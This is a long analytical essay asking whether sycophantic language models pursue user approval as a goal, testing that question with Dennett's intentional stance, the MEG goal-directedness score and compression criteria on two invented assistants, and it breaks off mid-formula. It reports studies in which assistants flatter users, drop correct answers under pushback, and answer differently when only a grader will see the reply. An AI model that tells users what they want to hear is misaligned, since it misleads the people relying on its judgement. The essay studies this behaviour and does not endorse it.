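# Is a sycophantic assistant an agent? Four criteria of goal-directedness applied to approval-seeking language models

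## Sycophancy, goals and the two example assistants

In AI research, an assistant is sycophantic when it accommodates a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of sound judgement. The assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each runs on a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer has trained the model further to answer questions and hold a conversation. A sycophantic assistant may confirm a mistaken calculation, admire a weak poem because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it.

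In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to gain something from them. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for their own advantage. Researchers disagree about whether sycophantic language models have any such motive. If they do, a sycophantic assistant has the goal of winning the user's approval and agrees with the user to get it. Otherwise, the assistant may simply have a bad habit of giving too much weight to whatever users assert. The difference would show in unfamiliar conditions, such as with users who dislike agreement. An assistant that pursues approval should stop agreeing with them, whereas one that only has the habit would continue.

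Approval here means the user's favourable reaction to an answer. An answer can agree with the user without getting their approval, since some people dislike yes-men.

### Forms and definitions

Most research concerns factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user appears to hold it, when the model would otherwise answer correctly. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it evaluates the user or the user's work. Most of the excessive praise in that evaluation concerned the results of people's work rather than their character or their way of working. A model can praise a user and correct her in the same reply. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that they could turn agreement and praise up or down separately inside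 a model, and concluded that sycophancy is not a single behaviour.

Assistants give biased feedback when their assessment of a piece of work depends on what the user says about it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems, first with no hint of the user's opinion and then with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. Comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

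It is less clear what counts as sycophancy beyond these three forms. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from "highly non-sycophantic" to "highly sycophantic". Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that any one expert could stand in for the rest. Most considered flattery sycophantic, while a deferential tone or an omitted criticism got ratings close to neutral. This disagreement affects how models are ranked. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, a benchmark that counts how often models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which looks for validation and uncritical acceptance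 of the user's framing.

Some authors also do not require the model to say something false. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic when three conditions hold: the user gives a cue (a belief, an assumption or a view of themselves), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift weakens factual grounding, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Politeness does not meet the last condition, and neither does changing position in response to good evidence. On this definition, a true answer can be sycophantic, for instance when the model accepts a correct claim without examining it.

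Factual sycophancy is the easiest form to test for a goal, because researchers can count departures from a right answer. It is also the least contested form, since the experts in the survey gave their highest rating to a model that switches from a correct to an incorrect position after the user objects. But a conclusion about factual sycophancy may not apply to praise or feedback. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for a mechanism common to factual sycophancy and these other forms and found no consistent evidence of one.

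### How researchers measure it

The standard method is to ask a model the same question twice. The neutral version contains only the question and its answer options, while the biased version adds a sentence in which the user backs a wrong option. If the model answers the neutral version correctly but follows the user in the biased one, the user's sentence changed its answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran this comparison on the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 and on two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, using multiple-choice questions from an academic test called MMLU-Pro. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in neutral form, so that they would not mistake ignorance for deference. The user's mistaken answer was the wrong option that a separate language model rated most plausible. The user stated it either in the first message, in words such as "I believe the answer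 is", or as a challenge after the model had answered. The score is the share of questions on which the model adopts the user's wrong option.

Sharma and colleagues ran earlier versions of the test on five assistants from 2023. A user who suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure" could lower accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. When the user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also took 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, named the wrong poet in the prompt and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the misattribution without comment.

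Current models vary widely in how often they accept a user's suggestion. In a comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. Half the suggestions were correct, so the figures measure openness to the user's claims in general, not just sycophancy. Conversation length also matters. According to Anthropic figures cited by Ye and colleagues, Claude, which Anthropic develops, was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. A test with a single exchange will therefore miss some sycophancy.

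A formal version of the measure needs the notion of a policy, the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which a system's inputs determine its outputs. For a language model the policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x, where x can include the whole conversation so far. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it does not. They then define the sycophancy of a policy as its average agreement over prompts in which the user's stance is false:

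S(π) = E[A(x, y)], with x drawn from the false-stance prompts and y from π(· | x).

This formula doesn't include the user's reaction, and neither does most of the experimental work. Batzner and colleagues sorted existing studies into five approaches, including invented user profiles, "Are you sure?" questions and misleading keywords, and found that none of the studies explicitly measured how people perceive the behaviour. The usual test has no real user, only a sentence in a prompt. They suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more accurate name for what such tests detect. They have some justification, because a study that records agreement but not approval cannot by itself establish that the model was seeking approval.

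### How training can produce it

We might suspect that assistants have approval as a goal because of how developers train them. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for prompt x is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as y's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

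If the people who compare answers tend to favour those that match their own beliefs, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and training will make the assistant agree more. The pressure to agree is probably uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds it in parts of the data, often where agreement is appropriate.

In the formal definitions of goal-directedness, a utility function is a score over outcomes that represents a goal. An analyst writes one down to ask whether a system behaves as though it were pursuing high values of it. The reward model, by contrast, is a piece of software, and the finished assistant ordinarily does not use it when answering a user. A policy trained with a reward model may pursue the reward model's score, the user's approval, or nothing at all.

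### Pursuit of approval or too much trust in the user

Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, so their definition already includes a goal. They take this usage from earlier work on AI safety, some of which also treated sycophancy as strategic or deceptive. Companies also describe sycophancy in terms of goals. When OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update in spring 2025, it wrote that the model "aimed to please the user" (OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)).

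Shapira, Cheng and Orgad think this gives the user too large a role. Models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in the prompt, a process the researchers call in-context updating. A user's assertion is one such piece of information, weak but not always worthless, and factual sycophancy occurs when the model gives it too much weight. The researchers base this partly on the finding that claims from other sources also change the models' answers, in some cases more than the user's claims do. If they are right, a sycophantic model is more like a reader who believes too easily than a person trying to please.

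Ye and colleagues take neither side. They treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming any intention behind it, because researchers cannot observe intent directly in most experiments. That is a sensible rule for a survey, but they still use the language of goals. They say that recent research has set motives aside in favour of an "approval-seeking behavioral pattern", and it is not obvious what "seeking" means if the model has no goal.

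The two accounts may be compatible, because one may explain how the behaviour arose and the other may describe what the model now does. Training on approval could produce a model that trusts users too much but has no goal, or one that detects what a given user is likely to approve of and answers accordingly. The human preferences and the reward model would be the same in both cases, so telling the two models apart requires a definition of having a goal and a way to apply it.

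### Four criteria

A system is goal-directed if it acts in pursuit of an outcome, and four definitions make this precise enough to apply to an assistant. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, ascribing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Under a compression criterion, a system is goal-directed to the extent that naming a goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Under a robustness criterion, a system pursues an outcome if it still brings it about after someone disturbs the conditions. Under causal definitions, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the outcome differently.

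For a sycophantic assistant, the four criteria become four questions about approval, which may have different answers. Does the statement "it is after the user's approval" predict the assistant's answers? Does it make a description of them shorter? Does the assistant still get approval when users or circumstances change? Would it answer differently if approval were earned in a different way?

### Which system, and which goal

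A tester can apply the criteria to "the assistant" only after specifying what that term includes. The narrowest choice is the trained model with its parameters fixed, which makes its policy a fixed function from text to probabilities over replies. Such a model can still respond to the prompt, including a remark about what the user likes, but it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

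Many deployed assistants can also store notes about a user between conversations, search the web or call other software. With memory, a user's past reactions can become part of the input to later answers, so the system as a whole can adapt to that person even though the model inside it stays the same. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

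The widest choice of system includes the training process. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes this signal probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers. Users react, the developer trains on their reactions, and the next version of the model answers differently. A system of this size might adapt to what people approve of even if each version of the model followed a rigid rule. That adaptation would belong to the larger system, even though the model alone would not show it.

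The tester also has to name a candidate goal, that is, an outcome for the utility function to score. At least four suggest themselves.

- Agreement: the utility is 1 when the answer endorses the user's claim and 0 otherwise.
- User approval: the utility is high when the user reacts favourably to the answer.
- Reward-model score: the utility is the number that the reward model would give the answer, whatever this user thinks of it.
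- The user's beliefs: the utility depends on what the user believes afterwards, for example on whether she still holds her original view.

The four utilities are easy to confuse because they overlap so much in everyday use, but an assistant could do well by one and badly by the rest. Suppose a user states a wrong date and detests being humoured. If the assistant endorses the date, it agrees with the user but loses the user's approval. The reward model may still score the endorsement highly, since it learned from other people, and the user may or may not go on believing the date.

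Agreement is the least demanding candidate for a goal, because it concerns the answer itself and requires no effect on the world. Saying that an assistant that often agrees has agreement as its goal comes close to restating the behaviour. A goal concerning the user's beliefs is more demanding. Experiments that Ye and colleagues review found that sycophantic conversations make people's attitudes more extreme and their beliefs overconfident. This effect is a reason to worry about such conversations, but it does not make the change in belief a goal of the model.

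Most of the dispute is about one candidate goal, user approval, and ordinary evidence can't settle whether an assistant has it. As long as users like agreement, an assistant that pursues approval can give exactly the same answers as one that merely trusts users too much.

### Two assistants with the same record

An invented example makes the difficulty precise. Two assistants answer yes-or-no factual questions, and each is right 90% of the time when asked neutrally. Users then say what they think the answer is, and they are right half the time. Ordinary users approve of agreement, and with them both assistants agree with 90% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones.

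The fixed-rule assistant gives the user's claim the same weight whatever the user approves of. The approval-seeking assistant gives ordinary users the same answers as the fixed-rule assistant, but its answers change when approval depends on something else. Two changes to the prompt reveal this difference. One is to add that the user approves of being corrected when wrong and of having a claim confirmed when it is right. The other is to add that the user will never see the answer, so it cannot win approval.

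| Condition | Fixed-rule assistant agrees with right / wrong claims | Approval-seeking assistant agrees with right / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| User approves of agreement | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% |
| User approves of correction | 90% / 60% | 90% / 10% |
| User cannot see the answer | 90% / 60% | 90% / 10%, whatever the user approves of |

The 10% figure is what one would expect if the user had no influence, because an assistant that gets a tenth of yes-or-no questions wrong will agree with a tenth of wrong claims by its own error. So at 90/10, the approval-seeking assistant has returned to its neutral accuracy of 90%. At 90/60, an assistant is right 90% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong, which averages to 65%. The user's claims therefore lower its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

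A careful assistant would give the users' claims no weight in this example. Users who are right half the time on yes-or-no questions do no better than chance, so their claims carry no information, provided that they do not do better on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Real users often know things that the assistant does not. The example also keeps the arithmetic easy by holding the assistant's agreement with right claims at 90%. An assistant that switched to the user's answer in five out of nine disagreements would agree with 60% of wrong claims, but it would also agree with about 96% of right ones.

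The two assistants are equally sycophantic by the usual measures. With ordinary users, S(π) is 0.60 for both. Subtracting the neutral rate gives a user influence of 50 percentage points for both. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad count only questions that the assistant gets right when asked neutrally. By that measure, the rate for both is 50 out of 90, or about 56%, assuming that the assistant always agrees with a user whose mistake it shares. Ordinary conversations can't distinguish the assistants, however many are sampled, because the two policies give the same probabilities on every ordinary prompt.

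The approval-seeking assistant is not a perfect flatterer either, since it agrees with ordinary users in 75% of conversations overall and agreeing every time would win approval in all of them. Either something besides approval affects its answers or it pursues approval imperfectly. Its name describes how its answers vary, but approval may not be its goal, because a list of separate rules, one for each kind of reader, would produce the same table.

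Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested a version of the condition in which the user cannot see the answer. They told models in some trials that the user would read the answer and might respond, and in others that only a private grader would see it. Factual correctness decided the score either way. A model like the approval-seeking assistant should follow the user's mistakes less often when only the grader would see the answer, while a model like the fixed-rule assistant should follow them equally often in both cases.

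## The intentional stance: does a wish for approval predict the answers?

Dennett's criterion judges what an assistant wants by what predicts its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) combines two views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. He argues that beliefs are objective, but that an observer can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction, and can confirm that they exist only if the strategy succeeds. Any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a true believer, whatever it is made of. Dennett had defended this position since *Intentional Systems* (1971) and admitted that he had won few converts.

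### Three ways to predict a system

The intentional stance has two competitors. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions are reliable only while the clock functions as designed, so predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

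An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when expecting the computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook. Dennett applies the strategy just as readily to thermostats, clams, apple trees and even lightning. If it works on lightning, we learn little from the fact that it also works on an assistant. It matters much more how well it works compared with the physical and design stances.

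For an assistant, the closest equivalent to a physical prediction is to run the model's arithmetic, which gives the probability of every reply but does not explain them. The design stance is awkward to apply because developers do not intend sycophancy, so an observer who relied on their intentions would expect accurate answers. A looser version describes the rule that the trained system actually follows, which is to give a user's assertion a particular weight. The fixed-rule assistant is named after this kind of description, which is the main rival to the claim that an assistant wants approval.

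Dennett also gives rules for choosing the beliefs and desires. The observer assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief has to be explained by a special history, such as an illusion or a lie. The observer attributes familiar basic desires to people, including comfort and the absence of pain, and needs a special story to attribute a bizarre one. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards where necessary.

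There is no familiar list of desires for language models. Training on human preferences could explain why an assistant would want approval, but it could equally explain why it would want to be accurate, since the people who compare answers presumably like correct ones too. Asking the assistant does not help much either. Dennett considers a person's own word the best evidence of a specific desire, but developers train assistants to talk like helpful assistants, and either of the two example assistants might say it loves truth.

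The predictions don't have to be perfect. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows six frames of 900 dots, each made by a program that draws five black bars and then adds some random noise. The bars remain a real pattern in a noisy frame as long as describing them and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot. Dennett also remarks that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. So an assistant may still count as an approval-seeker if it answers like one in three conversations out of four. But the hypothesis that it wants approval and the hypothesis that it wants to be right will both predict some answers correctly, so comparing them requires a common scale.

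### From a stance to a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides such a scale. It defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better than chance a utility function predicts a policy. MEG adapts a technique from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer which goal a system is pursuing, to measure how much a system behaves as though it were pursuing a given goal.

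The analyst first draws a causal diagram. For the example assistants, it has three variables: S, whether the user's claim is right; D, whether the assistant agrees; and T, whether the user approves. An arrow runs from S to D because the assistant has read the question, which determines whether the claim is right. Another runs from D to T because the user reacts to the answer. The analyst then proposes a utility function over T, such as 1 for approval and 0 otherwise.

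A utility function predicts behaviour only if the analyst also specifies how competent the system is. A single lapse would refute the prediction that the assistant always does the best thing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could attain, they pick the policy that attains exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. They measure randomness by entropy, and maximise it to avoid assuming anything about the system except how well it does. Together, these policies form the maximum entropy policy set for the utility function.

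When there is only one decision to make, every policy in the set has the same form:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]).

Here E[U | d, s] is the average utility of taking action d in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the policy picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the better action more reliably. A negative β describes a system that tends towards the worse action.

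The score of an actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. In words, the analyst looks up the probability that the model gave to each answer that the system really produced, averages the logarithms, and subtracts what a random guess would have scored. The analyst does this for the value of β that gives the best result, which is the one at which the model earns the same average utility as the real system. Natural logarithms give a result in units called nats. MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69.

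MacDermott and colleagues prove that the MEG score for a single decision among n options is never below 0, the score of a policy of pure chance, and never above log n. For a choice between two answers, the maximum is log 2, or 0.693. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy for the utility function. The only worst policy reaches it too, because MEG ignores direction. By this measure, an assistant that contradicted every ordinary user would be as strongly directed at approval as one that never contradicted anybody. They note that one could attach a minus sign to such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

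Multiplying the utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. If the analyst doubles the utilities, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. The score should have this property, since no one can say whether approval is worth 1 or 100. A system also scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect, because every policy then earns the same average utility and the set contains only the most random one.

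### Scores for the example assistants

Both example assistants agree with 90% of ordinary users' right claims and 60% of their wrong ones. These users approve of agreement, and the two kinds of claim are equally common. If approval is the goal, agreeing earns it whether the claim is right or wrong, so the model has to predict the same rate of agreement for both. Its best prediction is the average, 75%, at β = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The expected log-probability is then 0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25 = −0.562, which is 0.131 nats higher than the −0.693 for guessing.

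If the goal is accuracy, the model predicts the same rate of correct answers for both kinds of claim. The assistants are correct 65% of the time with ordinary users, and the same calculation gives 0.046. A goal of approval therefore predicts the answers better than a goal of accuracy does, but it doesn't predict the large gap between the two rates of agreement.

A mixture captures the gap. Let the utility be w times approval plus (1 − w) times accuracy. When the claim is right, agreeing earns both and disagreeing earns neither, so agreement is ahead by 1. When the claim is wrong, agreeing earns w and disagreeing earns 1 − w, so it is ahead by only 2w − 1. The formula turns these leads into log-odds of agreement:

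- right claims: β = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20
- wrong claims: β(2w − 1) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

This gives w = 0.59, and the model now reproduces both rates exactly.

| Attributed goal | Predicted agreement with right / wrong claims | β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 75% / 75% | 1.10 | 0.131 |
| Accuracy | 65% / 35% | 0.62 | 0.046 |
| 59% approval, 41% accuracy | 90% / 60% | 2.20 | 0.194 |

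The exact fit scores 0.194 rather than 0.693 because the assistants answer partly at random. No prediction based only on whether the claim is right could score higher on these answers. Predicting from approval alone reaches about two thirds of that limit.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest reading MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. At 0.131 nats per answer, the evidence after 100 answers will typically favor the approval model over a coin toss by about 480,000 to one. But a coin toss is a weak baseline. After the same 100 answers, a model that used only the two observed rates, with no assumption about goals, would be ahead of the approval model by about 560 to one.

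The table applies to both assistants. MEG depends only on the diagram and the policy, so no choice of utility function can distinguish the assistants with ordinary users. The fixed-rule assistant scores 59% for interest in approval, although approval makes no difference to its answers.

### Why an exact fit proves little

The mixture has two adjustable numbers and only two rates to reproduce, so its exact fit does not show that the assistants care somewhat more about approval than about the truth. Let a = βw be the pull of approval and b = β(1 − w) the pull of accuracy. Then the log-odds of agreement are a + b for right claims and a − b for wrong ones, and these equations have a solution for any two rates strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the mixture would fit an assistant that agreed with 30% of right claims and 80% of wrong ones just as exactly, giving it a mild liking for approval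 (a = 0.27) and a strong distaste for accuracy (b = −1.12).

So the mixture could not have failed. It also makes the same predictions as the bare rule "agree with 90% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones", but states them in terms of motives. For ordinary users, the intentional stance has no advantage over the looser design stance. It would have one if the analyst fixed the two numbers on one set of conversations and they then predicted a different set, in which approval and accuracy conflicted in a new way.

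The choice of beliefs adds yet more freedom to the interpretation. MEG evaluates a utility function with the actual probabilities in the diagram, which in effect credits the assistant with true beliefs. Dennett permits false ones if their history explains them. Suppose that an assistant's only goal is accuracy, but that it gives right claims a 94% chance of being right and wrong claims a 58% chance. With β = 2.5, it will agree with 90% of the right claims and 60% of the wrong ones. This is roughly how Shapira, Cheng and Orgad see sycophantic models, and the false beliefs may have arisen because users were mostly right in training. An assistant that wants to be accurate but trusts users too much can therefore produce the same record as one that wants approval and has true beliefs.

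In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows exactly how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a goal and a picture of its environment, which need not resemble the real one. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives the best possible chance of achieving the goal at least once in the imagined environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial.

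For a deterministic system, which always does the same thing in the same circumstances, McGregor and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is always an attribution for which its policy is the only best one. This attribution supposes that the system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. An assistant that always gives its most probable answer is deterministic, so a theorist can credit it with the belief that any other reply would lead to disaster, though nobody would learn anything from this. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet provide a way to tell which attributions are better than others, and they regard this as a crucial missing part of Dennett's idea. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on a system's memory and other resources.

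MEG avoids the trivial attributions only if the analyst restricts the candidate goals in advance. A Bayesian test of whether a system is an agent or a mere device restricts them differently, by penalising complicated goals, and belongs with the compression criterion.

### Agreement is a poor target

The same danger arises in MEG when the analyst chooses the wrong variable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions, because the analyst can give utility 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to everything else. They conclude that computing a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

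Agreement is a property of the answer's text. A program that prints "You are right" in reply to everything scores 0.693 for agreement, the highest possible score, but it would be odd to take this as proof that the program strongly desires to agree. The analyst should therefore score the user's reaction and measure it separately from the answer. This requires real users, or at least a realistic model of them, and finding out how they would have reacted to the answer the assistant did not give. MacDermott and colleagues state that MEG requires the ability to try out different policies in the environment, and that observational data alone is not enough.

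Measuring approval separately from agreement is necessary but not sufficient. If ordinary users approve of every answer that agrees with them and of nothing else, the approval and agreement data are identical, and the program that prints "You are right" also has a perfect score for approval. The two scores still coincide if users are less predictable. Suppose they approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them and 30% of those that do not. Agreement now raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so the best β doubles, and both example assistants still score 0.131. They would score the same even if agreement raised the chance of approval by only a tenth of a percentage point. The score drops only if the answer has no effect on approval, in which case it is zero.

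A theorem in the same paper shows that the problem is general. If a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose that users click a thumbs-up button when they approve, and that the answer affects the click only through their approval. Then an assistant that aims at clicks will score at least as high for approval as for clicks, even if approval is only a means to clicks.

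The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the answers. With two possible replies, one of which wins approval, a program that always gives the approved reply scores 0.693. With ten possible replies, nine of which win approval, a program that always gives the same approved reply scores only log(10/9), or 0.105, because almost any reply would have won approval. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal on a 4-by-10 grid while wind blows it towards a cliff. An agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. The score fell to 16.8 when the goal covered three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was aiming at it, so pleasing people who approve of nearly everything should count for little as evidence that an assistant seeks approval.

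If the analyst does not know the goal, MEG can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. In the grid experiment, the score from this search stayed between 32.1 and 35.4 regardless of the goal's size. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described its behavior better. A system may also be strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure, so a low score does not show that it is aimless.

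### Scores change with the users

MacDermott and colleagues also warn that MEG applies only to the situations in which the analyst measured it. The next table shows how much this can matter in the example by giving the scores for approval in each of the three conditions from the previous section.

| Condition | Fixed-rule assistant | Approval-seeking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User approves of agreement | 0.131 | 0.131 |
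| User approves of correction | 0.046 | 0.368 |
| User cannot see the answer | 0 | 0 |

Users who approve of correction reward accurate answers, so an assistant seeking their approval and one seeking accuracy would answer alike. The approval-seeking assistant wins these users' approval 90% of the time, and the fixed-rule assistant 65% of the time. The two assistants' scores differ here for the first time, but the approval-seeking assistant's score of 0.368 does not show that it wants approval, because an assistant that wanted only to be accurate would score the same.

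In the third condition, the user cannot see the answer, so no policy affects approval and both assistants score zero by definition. The fixed-rule assistant gives the same answers in all three conditions, so the drop in its approval score from 0.131 to 0.046 to zero comes entirely from the users.

In a mixed population, the result depends on the proportions. If half the users approve of agreement and half approve of correction, the fixed-rule assistant scores 0.082 and the approval-seeking assistant 0.229. If nine in ten approve of agreement, the scores are 0.120 and 0.148. A company that sampled its own traffic could easily miss the difference, because users who say they want correction may be rare there.

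MacDermott and colleagues think measuring how well each goal predicts behaviour after interventions may distinguish a true goal from a spurious one, but they leave this to future work. Such a test would also be closer to Dennett's account, which asks that a goal predict a large amount of behaviour. The fixed-rule assistant still endorses 60% of the mistaken claims made by users who like correction, so anyone who expects it to please these users will be wrong about most of those claims.

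### Motives fitted to real language models

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in small simulated worlds. The closest thing to the mixture calculation for actual assistants comes from cognitive science. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a mathematical model of politeness to language models' word choices. Erica Yoon and colleagues had developed the model for human speakers in 2020.

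In the experiment, someone who has made something, such as a cake or a poem, asks a knowledgeable speaker for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's real opinion on a scale from one to five stars. The language model chooses what to say from eight options: four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". Different versions of the prompt cast the model as an observer of the speaker, as the speaker, or as an assistant advising the speaker.

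The politeness model assigns each option a total utility with three parts:

- Informational utility is high if the listener will infer the true number of stars.
- Social utility is high if the listener will infer a large number of stars.
- Presentational utility is high if the listener will infer that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness.

Each part has a weight. Another number, φ, describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(α × total utility), so α plays the same role as β in MEG. Murthy and colleagues separately asked the language models which words were true of which star ratings, then inferred the weights, φ, and α from the choices.

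Yoon's human participants provide a baseline. When they were trying to be informative, the best-fitting φ was 0.49 and the weight on presentation was 0.62. When they were trying to be kind, the values were 0.37 and 0.44. Participants with both aims tended to say that a one-star cake was "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings and still conveys some information.

Murthy and colleagues tested models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without special instructions, the models favoured being informative over being kind. This preference was stronger in versions that reasoned before answering. Compared with no reasoning, φ was about 0.23 higher with a small amount of reasoning and about 0.21 higher with a medium amount. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, and more sharply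 than the same aims do in people.

The researchers expected a sycophantic speaker, who mainly wants to look kind, to show a low φ, a high presentational weight, and low weights on information and on real social benefit. This pattern appeared in every model family when the system prompt described "an assistant that wants to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback". The sharpest change came between no reasoning and a little reasoning. These results show that the method can detect a sycophantic aim supplied by a prompt, but not that the models have that aim without one, and their default answers suggest that they do not.

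Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on human or synthetic preferences. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of preference data or training algorithm. The data still made a difference, since training on a dataset that emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness produced a higher social weight than training on one that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. If these results carry over to larger models, an account of sycophancy based only on preference data will be incomplete.

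Such a fit lets an analyst say that one model's choices look more like those of a speaker who cares about kindness than another's do, and predict new choices within the same task. Murthy and colleagues found an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out answers with the fitted weights, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. That is a real improvement, but random weights are a weak baseline, like the coin toss in the case of MEG. Murthy and colleagues did not compare the politeness model with a description that mentions no motives, such as a table of how often each phrase goes with each star rating. The procedure returns three weights for any set of answers, including those of a system with no motives.

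These utilities also differ from approval. The social utility concerns what the listener will believe about the cake, and the presentational utility concerns what the listener will believe about the speaker. No listener ever responds, and nothing in the task makes approval depend on anything other than kind words. When the model is an observer, it is asked what some other speaker "would be most likely to say". It could answer well by knowing how tactful people talk, in which case the utility weights describe the motives of the people it is imitating.

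## Compression: is a goal the shortest description of the behaviour?

Unlike MEG, the compression criterion penalises complicated goals, because the description has to include the goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses this idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues describe a device by its input-output mapping, a function from everything that has happened so far to probabilities for the next output. They describe an agent by a utility function and assume it acts to score well on it. Any system can be described either way, so the question is which description is shorter.

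Three examples adapted from Dennett illustrate the compression criterion. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating below the set temperature" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network only reacts to the current board, so by this criterion an assistant with fixed parameters could be an agent too.

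To calculate the probability, the analyst gives each possible device d a prior weight w_d. Devices as a class then assign the outputs y, given the inputs x, the probability

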